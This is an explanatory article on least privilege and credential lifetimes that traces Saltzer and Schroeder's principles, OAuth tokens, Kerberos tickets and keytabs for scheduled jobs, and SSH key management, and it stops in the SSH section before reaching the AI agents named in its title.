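# Least privilege and short-lived credentials: from scripts and service accounts to AI agents

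## Credentials, privilege and expiry: the basic ideas

A credential is anything a person or program presents to a computer system to prove who it is or what it may do, such as a password, key, ticket, token or certificate. Two practices limit the harm someone can do with a stolen or leaked credential. Least privilege restricts what the credential allows, and a short lifetime restricts how long it works. Both matter most for programs that run unattended. Such a program cannot ask someone to type a password, so it needs a stored credential, and for decades that credential usually gave broad access and never expired. Engineers have since replaced part of this arrangement, but the problem has returned with AI agents, which are language models that use tools and choose their own actions to carry out a task.

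### A script that runs at night

Suppose a company has an unattended script that copies its customer database to a storage service at two every morning. The database accepts connections only from accounts it has on record, so an engineer has put an account name and password in a file beside the script, and the script sends both when it connects.

The database then checks the password against its own record to establish that the caller is who it claims to be, which is called authentication. It also checks whether the account may read the tables the script requests, which is called authorization. If the account has no right to read the customer table, the database refuses that request even when the password is correct.

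The account is the script's principal. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability". Everything the script does appears in the logs under the account's name. If the engineer had lent the script her own account, nobody could later tell from the logs which of the two deleted a table. Companies therefore usually create a service account, which only a program uses.

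A separate account also helps prevent accidents. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a user who is responsible for very valuable information and also uses the computer for unrelated work. They suggest that he log in for that work as a different principal, with no access to the valuable information, so that he cannot damage it by accident. The engineer's situation is similar, because she may occasionally need to delete tables but her backup script never does.

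### Least privilege and three related principles

The backup script has to read one database and add files to one storage area. It doesn't need to change customer records, read the payroll or erase last week's copies. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

The first reason given for least privilege is that it limits damage from accident or error. Suppose a typing mistake swaps the source and destination in a backup script, so that it tries to write an empty file over the live database. If the script's account has read-only access, the write fails, and the company loses one night's backup but keeps its customer records. The same limit applies to an attacker who copies the script's password file. The attacker can still read every customer record, which is a serious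 breach, but cannot alter or delete any of them.

Saltzer and Schroeder's other reason is that when fewer programs hold a privilege, they have fewer ways to interfere with one another, and unintended or improper use is less likely. Misuse is also easier to investigate. If forty scripts share an administrator's account and a table disappears, an engineer has to read forty scripts. If only three accounts can delete tables, she can start with those three. Saltzer and Schroeder compare the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know".

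Least privilege was one of eight design principles in the 1975 paper, and three of the others bear on stored credentials. One of these is fail-safe defaults, which means that a system starts with no access and grants specific permissions, instead of allowing everything that isn't prohibited. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone forgets to grant the backup a permission, the job fails and somebody finds out in the morning, but if someone forgets to write a prohibition, nothing breaks and the gap may stay open for years.

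Complete mediation means checking authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Psychological acceptability means making protection easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. An engineer who must work through eighty permission settings to let a script read one database will be tempted to give the script the administrator's password.

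Some of the principles have lasted better than others. Smith (2012), in *Security Design Principles*, reviewed twelve textbooks from the previous decade and found least privilege in almost every one. He judged that complete mediation and psychological acceptability no longer play a central role in practice. His reasons were that access decisions once made by one system are now split among several, and that permission settings are so hard to read that predicting their effect on even one user takes expertise. Textbooks are evidence only of what is taught, and an account can violate least privilege for years even at a company where everyone knows the principle. Hard-to-read permission settings are plausibly part of the reason.

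### Lists and tickets

A system needs a record of who may do what, and Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish two ways of keeping it. In a list-oriented system, the record stays with the resource and is called an access control list. They compare this to a store clerk checking a customer's name against a list of people with credit. In a ticket-oriented system, the user carries the permission, called a capability, like a door key. The lock tests only whether the key fits. In the backup example, the database might keep a list that gives the service account the right to read, while the storage service might accept an upload ticket, a string of characters that lets any program presenting it add files.

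Checking a ticket is faster than checking a list because the system makes one comparison instead of searching. But tickets are easy to pass on, which makes access hard to revoke. Suppose a file's owner gives another user a ticket and then realizes that the file contains confidential material. The recipient may have stored copies of the ticket anywhere or given them to other people without her knowledge. In the basic version of the design, she cannot disable those copies, and she cannot find out who has access without searching the whole system for them. She can destroy the file, but that also cuts off everyone she still trusts. With a list, she can see who has access and remove a name, and that user's next attempt fails.

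Designers in the 1970s already had partial remedies, such as keeping tickets only in working memory so that they vanished when the machine shut down. But as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, programs then need a way to get new tickets when the machine restarts. Every later scheme for short-lived credentials has had to solve the same problem, often with a bootstrap secret, a long-lived secret that the program uses to obtain the short-lived ones.

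Another remedy was indirection, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses to argue against the misconception that tickets can't be revoked. The owner hands out a ticket to a forwarder, a small object that passes requests along to the resource, and she keeps the ability to turn the forwarder off. Once she does, the recipient still holds his ticket, but it no longer gives access to the resource, either to him or to anyone he passed it to. This answers the objection, provided the owner set up the forwarder before handing out any tickets.

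Miller and colleagues also deny that lists and tickets are two forms of the same thing. People have to keep a list up to date, so in practice its entries name accounts, and every program running under an account gets all of that account's rights. A ticket can be given to a single running program, which is an advantage for least privilege. But their argument concerns systems that control how programs may communicate, and a ticket sent as a string of characters across an open network has no such protection.

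Saltzer and Schroeder observed that most real systems use both methods. The system checks a list to see who is entitled to access, then issues temporary tickets that the faster machinery behind the list accepts. Kerberos, MIT's network login system, later followed this pattern, as do most of the token systems that cloud services use today.

The modern ticket is typically a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines this as a token that anyone who holds it can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. OAuth is a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the user's password. In one design from the 1975 paper, the hardware marked each ticket with a special bit, and ordinary instructions could not produce a marked ticket. A bearer token, by contrast, is plain text. Length and randomness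 make it hard to guess, or a digital signature makes it hard to forge, but anyone who sees it can make a copy that works equally well.

### Scope and lifetime

A credential's scope is the set of operations it allows and the resources it allows them on. Its lifetime is the time from its issue to its automatic expiry. People often conflate the two as "limited access", although a credential can have a narrow scope and a long lifetime, or the reverse.

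| | Long lifetime (months, years or no end) | Short lifetime (minutes or hours) |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad scope** | The password to an email account: it opens everything there until someone changes it | A login session at an online bank: it allows whatever the customer may do, and ends after some minutes |
| **Narrow scope** | A link to one shared document, for reading only, with no end date | An approval for a single card payment, good for a few minutes |

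Administrators know broad but short-lived privileges from the Unix command sudo. Smith notes that it lets a user temporarily apply an administrator's rights to a single task.

*OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, 2013), a catalog of threats to OAuth, treats limits on a token's scope and lifetime as separate measures and lists the benefits of each. The only benefit on both lists is reducing the impact of a leaked token. A narrow scope also reduces the impact of a token issued to malicious software and of a powerful token issued by mistake. A short lifetime also protects against replay, in which an attacker reuses a captured token, and against guessing, since the attacker has less time to try.

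The company needs to limit both what the backup script's credential can do and how long it lasts. If the script has an administrator's token that expires after an hour, a bug can wipe the database in the first minute, because expiry doesn't stop a program from misusing a credential that is still valid. With a read-only password that never expires, the bug couldn't wipe the database, but someone who copied the password could keep reading new customers' details for years.

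Jones and Hardt recommend that bearer tokens last an hour or less. Lodderstedt bases the lifetime on the risk, suggesting a few minutes for a token that makes payments and hours for one that reads an address book. He adds that the lifetime should also depend on how soon a change in permissions should take effect, because a token issued before the change may keep working until it expires.

Short lifetimes have drawbacks. The issuer's and the service's clocks must agree closely, and programs have to renew their tokens more often or send the user back to approve the access again. A script running at two in the morning has no user available, so if the copy takes three hours and the token lasts one, the script must be able to renew the token alone. That requires another credential, which must also be protected.

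### Rotation, revocation and expiry

A credential can stop working in three ways. Rotation replaces it with a new one and disables the old one. Revocation disables it before it expires. Expiry disables it automatically at a time set when it was issued.

Rotating credentials by hand is laborious. The engineer has to change the backup password in the database and in every file that contains a copy, and if she misses one, a job fails that night. Saltzer and Schroeder had already noted another problem when people must memorize the secret, which is that frequent changes to random passwords lead users to write them down. But rotation on a fixed schedule shuts out a thief nobody has noticed. It is in effect expiry carried out by hand, and it works only if someone keeps to the schedule and disables the old credential.

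Revocation is quicker, but it depends on how the service checks the credential. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) contrasts two designs. In the first, the token is a reference that the service looks up with the issuer on every request. Once the issuer cancels the token, the next request fails. This is complete mediation, but it requires an extra message for each request. In the second, the token is self-contained, so the service can verify it without contacting the issuer. This avoids the extra message, but a cancellation does not reach the service unless somebody builds a separate channel for it. Lodderstedt and colleagues offer short-lived tokens as an alternative. The issuer declines to renew the token, and access ends when the current one expires. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), still a draft in February 2026, proposes a standard way for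 a security tool to have all of a user's tokens revoked at once.

Even instant revocation helps only if somebody suspects a theft. Copying a password file leaves the original in place, so the backup runs as usual the next night. Lodderstedt describes a form of rotation that can expose a copy, in which the issuer replaces a program's renewal token every time the program uses it. If a thief has a copy, either he or the program eventually presents an outdated token. The issuer cannot tell which one is the thief, so it revokes access for both. This catches only a thief who tries to renew, and it causes trouble where several machines share one token.

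Otherwise discovery tends to be slow. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, gives a median detection time of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, and for North Korean operatives who had taken remote IT jobs, the median was 122 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These figures cover intrusions of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to how long a stolen credential goes unnoticed. Over 14 days, a one-hour token copied on the first day would have been useless for nearly all of that time even if nobody noticed the theft, while a password with no expiry date would have worked throughout.

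The comparison overstates the benefit of expiry because it assumes that the thief took a copy and left. Many of the intruders in Mandiant's figures were still inside the network. An intruder who can still read the backup machine's files can take the next day's token when it arrives, or the bootstrap secret used to fetch it.

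## 1988 to 1995: Expiring tickets and the job that runs at night

By the late 1980s MIT was issuing credentials that expired within a working day, using Kerberos, the login system for its campus network of shared workstations, Project Athena. According to Steiner, Neuman and Schiller (*Kerberos*, 1988), Kerberos had been the network's only means of authentication since January 1987, for 5,000 users, 650 workstations and 65 servers. When a credential expired, someone had to type a password to get a new one. Nobody was there to do that for jobs scheduled in the middle of the night, so administrators gave those jobs a key that stayed on disk and worked until somebody replaced it.

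### From password to service ticket

An Athena workstation could not reliably identify its user to a file server. Anyone sitting at one had complete control of it and could restart it from their own tape, and MIT did not keep the administrator password secret. The file server therefore needed proof of identity from the user, who needed a way to provide it without sending a password across a network where others might be listening.

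Kerberos solves this with a central server that shares a secret key with every principal. A user's key is a number derived from her password, while a service such as mail usually has a random number. In the 1988 version, a login and a first look at the mail went like this:

1. The user types her name, and the workstation sends it to the central server. The server replies with a ticket-granting ticket, which is a credential for obtaining other credentials, and a session key, a random number made for this login. It encrypts the reply with the user's key.
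2. The workstation asks for her password, computes her key from it and decrypts the reply. It keeps the ticket and the session key, and erases the password and her own key from memory.
3. When she opens her mail, the workstation sends the ticket-granting ticket to the central server, with proof that it holds the session key, and asks for a ticket to the mail server. It receives a service ticket and a second session key, and she doesn't have to type her password again.
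4. The workstation sends the mail server the service ticket and an authenticator, a short message giving her name, the workstation's network address and the current time. It encrypts the authenticator with the second session key.
5. The mail server decrypts the ticket with its own key. Inside are her name, the workstation's address, the time of issue, the lifetime and a copy of the session key, which the server uses to decrypt the authenticator. If the details match, the ticket has not expired and the authenticator is at most a few minutes old, it lets her in.

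The mail server does all this without contacting the central server. The ticket works only there, and the file server would refuse it.

Unlike a bearer token, a Kerberos ticket can't be used without its session key, which an eavesdropper who copies the ticket from the network doesn't have. But the workstation has to store the ticket and key together, and a thief who copies both can pass as the user. The ticket includes a network address, which was meant to make a stolen ticket harder to use from another machine. Bellovin and Merritt (1990), in *Limitations of the Kerberos Authentication System*, thought the address added no security against an attacker who controls the network, since he can fake it.

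They also doubted that the authenticator's short life, typically five minutes, was enough to stop an eavesdropper from reusing a recorded ticket and authenticator. Dan Nessett (1989) had made the same objection in *some comments on Kerberos*. Jerome Saltzer (1989), co-author of the 1975 paper on least privilege and technical director of Project Athena, replied on the Kerberos mailing list that a service that needed to prevent this should remember every authenticator until it expired, and that expiry times were short to keep that list short. This design was sound, but Kohl, Neuman and Ts'o (1991) acknowledged in *The Evolution of the Kerberos Authentication Service* that the Version 4 software MIT distributed did not keep such a list.

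Kerberos limited how long a ticket lasted and which service it worked for, but not what the user could do there. Saltzer stated that Kerberos provided authentication and left authorization to each service. A thief with a stolen mail ticket could therefore do anything with the mail that its owner could. Nessett described a worse case, in which one server must fetch something from another on a user's behalf. If the first server poses as the user, it gains access to everything she has, which violates least privilege. Steiner and colleagues listed this as an open problem. Kerberos version 5 later added proxy tickets, which let a user authorize a print server, for example, to fetch her files from one particular file server.

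### Why eight hours

In 1988 the ticket-granting ticket lasted eight hours. A service ticket lasted for the service's default period or the time left on the ticket-granting ticket, whichever was shorter, so a user couldn't extend her session by requesting a new service ticket just before the ticket-granting ticket expired. After eight hours, the next program that needed Kerberos failed, and she had to type her password again. Logging out destroyed her tickets early.

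Steiner and colleagues describe the choice of ticket lifetime as a tradeoff between security and convenience. In their examples, tickets can be stolen when a user forgets to log out of a public workstation, or when someone with administrator rights on a shared computer finds other people's tickets. Shorter lifetimes reduce that risk but make users type their passwords more often. The paper lists the tradeoff among its unresolved issues and gives no rule for balancing the two.

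Steve Miller (1988), one of the designers, defended the short limit on ticket lifetimes on the mailing list that July. His main concern was tickets left behind on open workstations. He added that Kerberos had no way to revoke a ticket, so a ticket stayed valid until it expired unless a service had been told some other way to reject it. Saltzer later conceded that someone who collected tickets for interesting services could keep using them for up to eight hours after an administrator had removed him from the database. Quick revocation had not been a design goal, and Kerberos relied on expiry to end access.

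Miller was answering a complaint about Kerberos ticket lifetimes from Mike Kazar of Carnegie Mellon University, in *using Kerberos with AFS, some comments* (1988). Kazar wanted the university's Andrew File System (AFS), which stored users' files on central servers, to accept Kerberos tickets. AFS's own tickets lasted 25 hours, and users repeatedly complained that this was too short. Kerberos tickets couldn't last even that long, because version 4 recorded a ticket's lifetime in eight bits as a number of five-minute units, which gives a maximum of 255 units, or 21¼ hours. Kazar asked for sixteen bits, enough for 227 days. He didn't want tickets to last weeks by default, but he thought two weeks reasonable for certain applications.

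In *short Kerberos ticket times*, Craig Finseth (1988) described one such case at the Minnesota Supercomputer Center, where a single job might run for more than two weeks. Staff stopped and restarted jobs during maintenance between two and five in the morning. Finseth asked whether they would have to tell researchers to get up and log in so their jobs could use those hours. He anticipated this problem but had not yet run into it.

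Miller didn't think it unreasonable to ask researchers to log in once a day, and remarked that nobody had claimed "that security is free". Kazar replied (1988) that the researchers did find it unreasonable and had told him so. They liked to start a long job and leave for the weekend. Most had set up cron, the Unix program that runs commands on a schedule, to log them in again periodically. When they made a mistake in the setup and lost their work, they blamed the people who ran the file system.

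Kazar didn't explain how these jobs logged in, but a program can't log in unattended without a password or a key derived from one, so the researchers had presumably left one on disk. If so, the 25-hour limit had led them to create the kind of permanent, copyable secret that expiring tickets were meant to replace. Miller was thinking of public workstations that anyone could tamper with, while Kazar's researchers had physically secure machines and wanted tickets that lasted about 72 hours.

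### The question about 3 a.m.

In January 1992, Mark Linehan of IBM asked the Kerberos mailing list how others handled scheduled jobs, in a message titled *cron jobs and ticket lifetimes*. Logging out normally deletes a user's tickets, so a job that ran at three in the morning, after the user had logged out, would have none to use. If the user stayed logged in, the tickets might expire before the job began. Switching the machine off and on would also erase the stored tickets but leave the job scheduled.

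Jon Rochlis of MIT (1992) answered two days later. Most MIT users didn't run scheduled jobs, because they worked at public workstations that people used in turn. People with workstations in their offices could either limit the job to files on the same machine, which didn't require Kerberos, or run it as a "pseudo user", a principal that belonged to no person and whose key was kept in a file called a srvtab. Rochlis warned that such an identity was only as secure as the workstation that stored its key. MIT already used pseudo-users for some servers and had put them on AFS access lists.

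Servers that used Kerberos had kept permanent secrets in srvtab files from the beginning. A mail server, for example, needs its own key to decrypt the tickets that users send it, and nobody wants to type that key each time the server restarts. When administrators added a service, they therefore generated a random key and installed it in a file on the server's machine, by default /etc/srvtab. Steiner and colleagues compare the file's role for a server to that of a password a user types at a terminal. Later versions of Kerberos call the file a keytab.

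A scheduled job used the same kind of file to obtain tickets. It followed the login steps above with the stored key instead of a password, received a ticket-granting ticket, and then worked like any user's program. The srvtab is therefore the earliest bootstrap secret in this history. The ticket expired after some hours, but the key worked until an administrator changed it. Until then, anyone who could read the file could use the key to get new tickets.

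Bellovin and Merritt had already warned against the practice. They saw Kerberos as a way to authenticate a person at a keyboard, and thought that using it for one computer's background programs to contact another could cause trouble, because ordinary computers had nowhere safe to store a key. An intruder who stole a machine's own key could probably impersonate every user of that machine, since other computers would accept the requests it sent on users' behalf, including those from scheduled jobs. Bellovin and Merritt considered the theft of session keys less serious because these were limited in "lifetime and scope".

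They proposed an attached hardware unit that would use keys without ever releasing them to the computer. An intruder who controlled the computer could still order the unit to make bogus tickets, but he couldn't take the key. This was a real improvement, though the typical machine of 1990 didn't have the necessary hardware.

### What a thief would gain from each workaround

Version 5, specified in *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Kohl and Neuman, 1993), gave each ticket a start time and an expiry time, which removed the 21¼-hour ceiling. Kohl and Neuman also describe a problem with long jobs. If a ticket is valid for weeks, a thief can use it for weeks. If a program instead gets short-lived tickets and replaces them periodically, it must keep its secret key available, which they call "an even greater risk". Version 5 offered two kinds of ticket that let a program avoid storing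 the key.

A renewable ticket has two expiry times. Before the first, which might come after eight hours, the program can exchange the ticket for a fresh one, and it can keep doing this until the second. At each exchange the central server can check the ticket against a list of those reported stolen. If the program misses a renewal, perhaps because the machine was off, the ticket can no longer be renewed and somebody has to log in again. OAuth's refresh tokens later split a login into short periods in a similar way.

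Someone who copies a renewable ticket and its session key can renew it too. In 2012 an AFS administrator, Jayen Ashar, asked what security renewable tickets added if a thief could keep renewing until the final expiry. Jeffrey Altman (2012), in *token lifetime*, answered that the central server could refuse the next renewal, and that its logs would show where renewal requests came from. Both benefits depend on someone suspecting a theft or reading the logs. With a seven-day limit, an unnoticed thief can use the ticket for up to a week, but if the owner reports the theft, the server can cut that to what remains of the current eight hours.

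Postdated tickets were for batch systems, which hold jobs in a queue until a computer is free. A user who submits a job on Friday for Sunday night can request a ticket that starts on Sunday. Services must reject the ticket until a program activates it by presenting it to the central server after the start time. A thief who copies the ticket from the queue on Saturday can't use it that day, and can never use it if the owner reports the theft before the ticket becomes active. If nobody reports the theft, the thief can presumably activate the ticket on Sunday.

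Tickets with a future start time make Linehan's problem much easier for a single job, as Rochlis expected them to. But a backup that runs every night for years needs a new ticket each night, and nobody is there to request one. Renewable tickets also run out. The limit was seven days at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, and at Jason Edgecombe's site (*Long-running jobs with renewal of krb5 tickets and AFS tokens*, 2009), although another participant in that discussion had seen sites allow months. For permanent jobs, administrators went back to storing keys, and what a thief could do with a stolen key depended on whose it was.

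The simplest choice was the user's own account. The University of Groningen (2013) published instructions for making a keytab from it, warning that the keytab "is worth a password" because anyone who could read it could do anything to the user's home directory that the user could. The university told users to store the file in a temporary directory on the local disk, because cron couldn't read anything in the home directory without the key.

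Fermilab (2006) described a narrower arrangement in its manual. A user ran a program called kcroninit on the machine where the job would run and typed her password once. The program created a new principal, named after her, the word "cron" and the machine, and wrote a keytab for it. She then put the command kcron in front of the job in her schedule. A thief who copied this keytab could reach her files in AFS, but he did not get her own key. He could log in to accounts on other machines only if somebody had added the cron principal to their lists of permitted users. She could delete the principal with one command and keep her password, and an investigator could tell from its name which machine to examine. The laboratory's programmers still maintain the tool, and fermitools' *kcron* describes its purpose as running scheduled jobs without putting personal credentials in a keytab.

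Stanford also used separate principals. Russ Allbery (2012) explained on the AFS mailing list that its cron service created a principal for each user, and the user then gave it access to the appropriate directories. If the user chose those directories narrowly, a thief who stole the principal's credentials would get only them and not the rest of the user's files. Booker Bense (2012), in the same exchange, called the method "Secure, but inflicts a lot of user pain", because people had to keep adjusting access lists until the job ran. Edgecombe had received similar advice in 2009 but decided that extra principals would annoy his users and his boss. He planned to tell people to store their results on the local disk or log in again every week.

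Bense was describing how SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, had avoided this trouble. SLAC put the file system's own service key on the machine that ran the scheduled jobs. AFS servers use that key to check whether a token is genuine, so a program that has it can make a valid token for any user, or open an existing token and write in a later expiry date. Users did not have to set up anything. But a thief who copied the key could also make tokens for any user, and expiry would not limit him because he could choose the date. He could get into only AFS, because the key could not be used to make tickets for other Kerberos services.

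Bense listed this among the "wrong ways" to do the job, but he doubted that Kerberos had a right one. He wanted a key that worked only from certain machines and only to run certain programs. SSH keys came close to this but had their own problems. More generally, he argued that any cron system has to be able to act as each person whose jobs it runs. A central cron machine therefore holds everybody's keys in some form, and everyone has to trust its administrator.

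Oracle accepted that argument in its Solaris operating system and limited the damage. *Kerberos Authentication of Batch Jobs* (Oracle, 2014) explains that a job could run without exposing the user's long-term key. The cron machine used its own key to obtain tickets on the user's behalf, and under Oracle's procedure an administrator listed the services those tickets could be for. *Configuring Delayed Execution for Access to Kerberos Services* (Oracle, 2014) warns that someone who took over the machine could still impersonate users, but only to the listed services. Such a takeover would expose many more people than the theft of a kcron keytab, but far less than the theft of SLAC's key if the list is short.

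Portland State University's *Cron Jobs and Kerberos* advises users to avoid the problem by running scheduled jobs on servers without Kerberos if at all possible.

### How long a stolen credential works

If a thief copies a credential with lifetime L at a random moment, the time remaining is equally likely to be anything from zero to L, so the average is L/2. A stolen eight-hour ticket works for four hours on average. A stolen key that an administrator replaces every 90 days works for an average of 45 days, or 270 times as long.

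The thief can use the credential until it expires or the owner notices the theft and disables it, whichever comes first. Suppose the owner revokes it at a time D after the theft, and D is shorter than L. With probability 1 − D/L, the credential has more than D left to run, and the thief gets the full D. Otherwise it expires first, and he gets D/2 on average. The overall average is D − D²/(2L).

The table applies this to several of the credentials above. For D it uses the median detection times that Mandiant reported for 2025 (14 days for all intrusions and 122 days for espionage). The table assumes that the owner disables the credential as soon as she detects the theft, and that the thief of a renewable ticket keeps renewing it.

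| Credential | Average use if nobody notices | If the owner notices after 14 days | If the owner notices after 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute ticket | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Eight-hour ticket | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Ticket renewable for seven days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| Key replaced every 90 days | 45 days | 12.9 days | 45 days |
| Key never replaced | No limit | 14 days | 122 days |

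If the owner notices a theft in two weeks, replacing the key every 90 days shortens the thief's access only from 14 days to 12.9. If she takes four months, it shortens that access by 77 days. The figures for tickets are the same in every column because tickets expire long before anyone notices the theft. This matters because the system couldn't revoke them.

The averages somewhat overstate the protection that short lifetimes give, because a thief can choose when to strike. If a nightly job fetches a new ticket when it starts and a thief copies it a minute later, he has almost the full eight hours to use it. Expiry also may not end access that has already begun. Miller pointed out that most systems check permissions only when a program opens a file, so a program that opened the file before its ticket expired can go on reading it.

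Robbert Eggermont (2015) of Delft University of Technology mentioned that he had used one-minute tickets in cron jobs for years. But each job obtained its ticket with a keytab, which the account running the job had to be able to read. An intruder with that account's rights could copy the keytab and keep access for as long as the key remained valid. One of the last two rows of the table would then apply.

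### When a short lifetime gains nothing

Expiry does not stop a thief who still has access to the machine that renews the credential. Ashar made this point in his exchange with Altman, while asking to raise the 30-day AFS limit. He was more worried about theft than code-breaking, and he argued that someone who can steal a ticket once without being noticed can probably do it again. He asked whether there was much difference between 30 days and 300. There is if the thief copies a ticket only once, because the average time he can use it rises from 15 days to 150. But an intruder who stays on the machine for two months has access for two months under either limit, and even with one-hour tickets.

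An intruder who can read the keytab can copy it once and request tickets from elsewhere until an administrator changes the key. If the administrator changes it while the intruder is still on the machine, he can copy the new one too. The administrator therefore has to remove the intruder before replacing the key. Even then, tickets the intruder has already obtained may work for another eight hours.

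A short lifetime is also useless against a thief who needs only seconds. Nessett noted in 1989 that a program installed to capture passwords needs very little time, and that a few minutes are ample for one that captures and resends messages. Bellovin and Merritt explained that a window that seems short to a person is long for an attacker, because he has everything ready before he steals a ticket, including the software to use it.

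The company with the nightly backup could lose a great deal in five minutes. A connection of 100 megabits per second can carry 3.75 gigabytes in that time, which may be the entire customer database. A command to delete a table takes about a second. The backup's read-only permission would block the deletion but not the copying.

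## 1995 to 2015: SSH keys and the accounts used by programs

Kerberos depends on a central server and on administrators who maintain its list of principals, and many Unix sites had neither. When engineers there wanted one machine to run commands on another, they used rsh, the Unix remote shell, with a file called .rhosts. This file was in a user's home directory on the destination machine and listed the machines and accounts the user trusted. The destination let those callers in without a password, so scheduled jobs didn't have to store one. But it identified callers by network address or name, and an attacker could fake either.

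Tatu Ylonen (1995), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, introduced a free replacement called SSH (Secure Shell), written at Helsinki University of Technology. SSH encrypted the whole connection, and a machine listed in .rhosts now had to prove its identity with a cryptographic key. Ylonen reported in *SSH* (1996) that thousands of sites in at least 50 countries were using it by that March. SSH also let users log in with their own keys, which became the usual way for unattended programs to log in.

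### How key login works

An engineer generates a pair of mathematically related keys. The private key stays on the machine that will make the connection. She adds the public key to a file called authorized_keys, which belongs to one account on the destination machine. From then on, anyone who has the private key can log in to that account.

In the 1996 version, the client first compared the server's key with a copy saved from an earlier connection, to check that it had reached the right machine. The two then set up encryption, and the client named an account and a public key. If the key was on the account's list, the server used it to encrypt a random 256-bit number and sent the result. Only the matching private key could decrypt the number. The client decrypted it and returned a digest, a short value computed from the number and data specific to that connection. The server computed the digest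 too and compared the two. Later versions use a digital signature instead, but the engineer still puts one key on each machine.

The server never receives the private key, whereas a database that checks a password has to receive the password. The server also doesn't store any secret for the user, so a thief who copies its authorized_keys file can't log in with it. *sshd(8)*, the manual page for the server program in OpenSSH, a widely used version of SSH, describes the file's contents as "not highly sensitive".

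Key login was also easy to set up. An engineer could connect two machines by adding one line to a file, without a central server and often without anyone's approval. SSH came with Unix and Linux systems, routers and firewalls. The common file-transfer programs scp and sftp ran over it.

### Why automated keys were stored unencrypted

A user can protect a private key with a passphrase. SSH uses the passphrase to encrypt the key file, so a thief who copies the file still has to guess the passphrase. Ylonen also supplied an agent, a background program that keeps the decrypted key in memory and answers servers for the user, so the user doesn't have to type the passphrase at every login.

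Nobody is there to type a passphrase when a job starts at two in the morning. An engineer could start an SSH agent by hand each time the machine restarted, but after an overnight restart the jobs would fail until she came in. Engineers therefore usually left the keys for automated jobs on disk as unencrypted files, much as Kerberos administrators did with keytabs.

Ylonen, Turner and colleagues (2015) considered two ways to give a script the passphrase for its SSH key and saw little benefit in either. Their guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was published as *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* (NIST IR 7966). The first option was to write the passphrase into the script, but a thief who can read the key file can usually read the script too. The second was to have the script fetch the passphrase from a vault,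 a server that stores secrets and releases them to approved callers. Ylonen and colleagues expected this to add limited security and a lot of maintenance. If the script identifies itself to the vault with a stored password (a bootstrap secret), the thief can use that password too. A vault can still record each request and let an administrator change a secret in one place.

### Keys without an owner

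By 2015, according to Ylonen and colleagues, some large enterprises had hundreds of thousands or even millions of SSH keys for automated access. These keys often provided many more ways into a server than its human users' accounts. A sizable share of them gave access to administrator accounts or to accounts that held database files or critical software. Many organizations didn't know how many keys they had set up or who had copies.

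The guidance gives no source for these numbers. Ylonen worked for SSH Communications Security and Turner for Venafi. Both companies sold software for managing keys, so Ylonen and Turner had a commercial reason to stress the problem, although they had presumably also seen inside more large networks than most people. The numbers show how bad the problem could get at big companies but not what was typical.

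Keys could accumulate in this way because an ordinary authorized_keys entry has no expiry date. When a company retires an application, the application's key keeps working until someone deletes the entry. Leaving it in place breaks nothing, but deleting it may stop a job that everyone has forgotten. Ylonen and colleagues advise watching the logs for six to twelve months before removing a key that seems unused. That period should include a test of the disaster-recovery systems, which may not use their keys at any other time.

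The simplest failure is a leaked key. Someone may have copied it from the machine or a backup, or malware may have collected it. An administrator who has left the company may also still have a working key. Ylonen and colleagues therefore recommend replacing an automated key whenever an administrator responsible for it leaves or changes jobs.

A backdoor key is an SSH key added to get around a company's controls. Some companies require administrators to connect through a system that records everything they do. An administrator who is already logged in to a server can generate a new key pair, add the public key to authorized_keys and then connect directly, without being recorded. An intruder can do the same, and the extra line may go unnoticed for years. The recommended defense is to keep authorized_keys files where ordinary accounts can't change them.

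People also use keys for unintended purposes. A key meant for file transfers may let its holder send other network traffic through the SSH connection, where the company's monitoring can't see it. It may also open a full command line if an administrator forgets to limit the key to one command. *Configuring Authorized Keys for OpenSSH*, a guide from Ylonen's company, lists this as a common mistake in file-transfer setups.

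Keys also let an intruder move from machine to machine. Suppose a test server has a key for the build server, and the build server has a key for the database server. An intruder who breaks into the test server can reach the database server in two steps, even though nobody decided to give the test server that access. Ylonen and colleagues thought that in many organizations an attacker who got into the first few servers could probably reach most of the others. They advised against letting one account both accept key logins and hold keys for other machines.

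Expiry would have disabled the forgotten keys and many of the leaked ones. It would have done much less to stop an intruder from moving between machines, because he could use any keys he found that were still valid. Limiting what each key allows stops that movement.

### A key that works from one address and runs one command

SSH could already limit a key in this way, and an authorized_keys entry can come close to the credential Bense had wanted for scheduled jobs at SLAC. Suppose the company changes its nightly backup so that a backup machine, at the address 192.0.2.10, logs in to the database server and collects a copy of the customer records. The engineer adds this line on the database server:

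```
restrict,from="192.0.2.10",command="/usr/local/bin/dump-customers" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... nightly-backup
```

The "from" option makes the server refuse the key from any other address. The "command" option makes the server run the dump program no matter what command the caller sends. The "restrict" option turns off interactive terminals and forwarding (using the server as a relay to other machines). The rest of the line is the public key, shortened here, and a label.

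A thief who copies the private key can't log in from his own computer, because the database accepts the key only from the backup machine's address. He also has to break into the backup machine, or tamper with the routers so that his traffic seems to come from its address. The attack is easier if the backup machine reaches the database through a device that gives many machines the same address, because the key then works from any of them.

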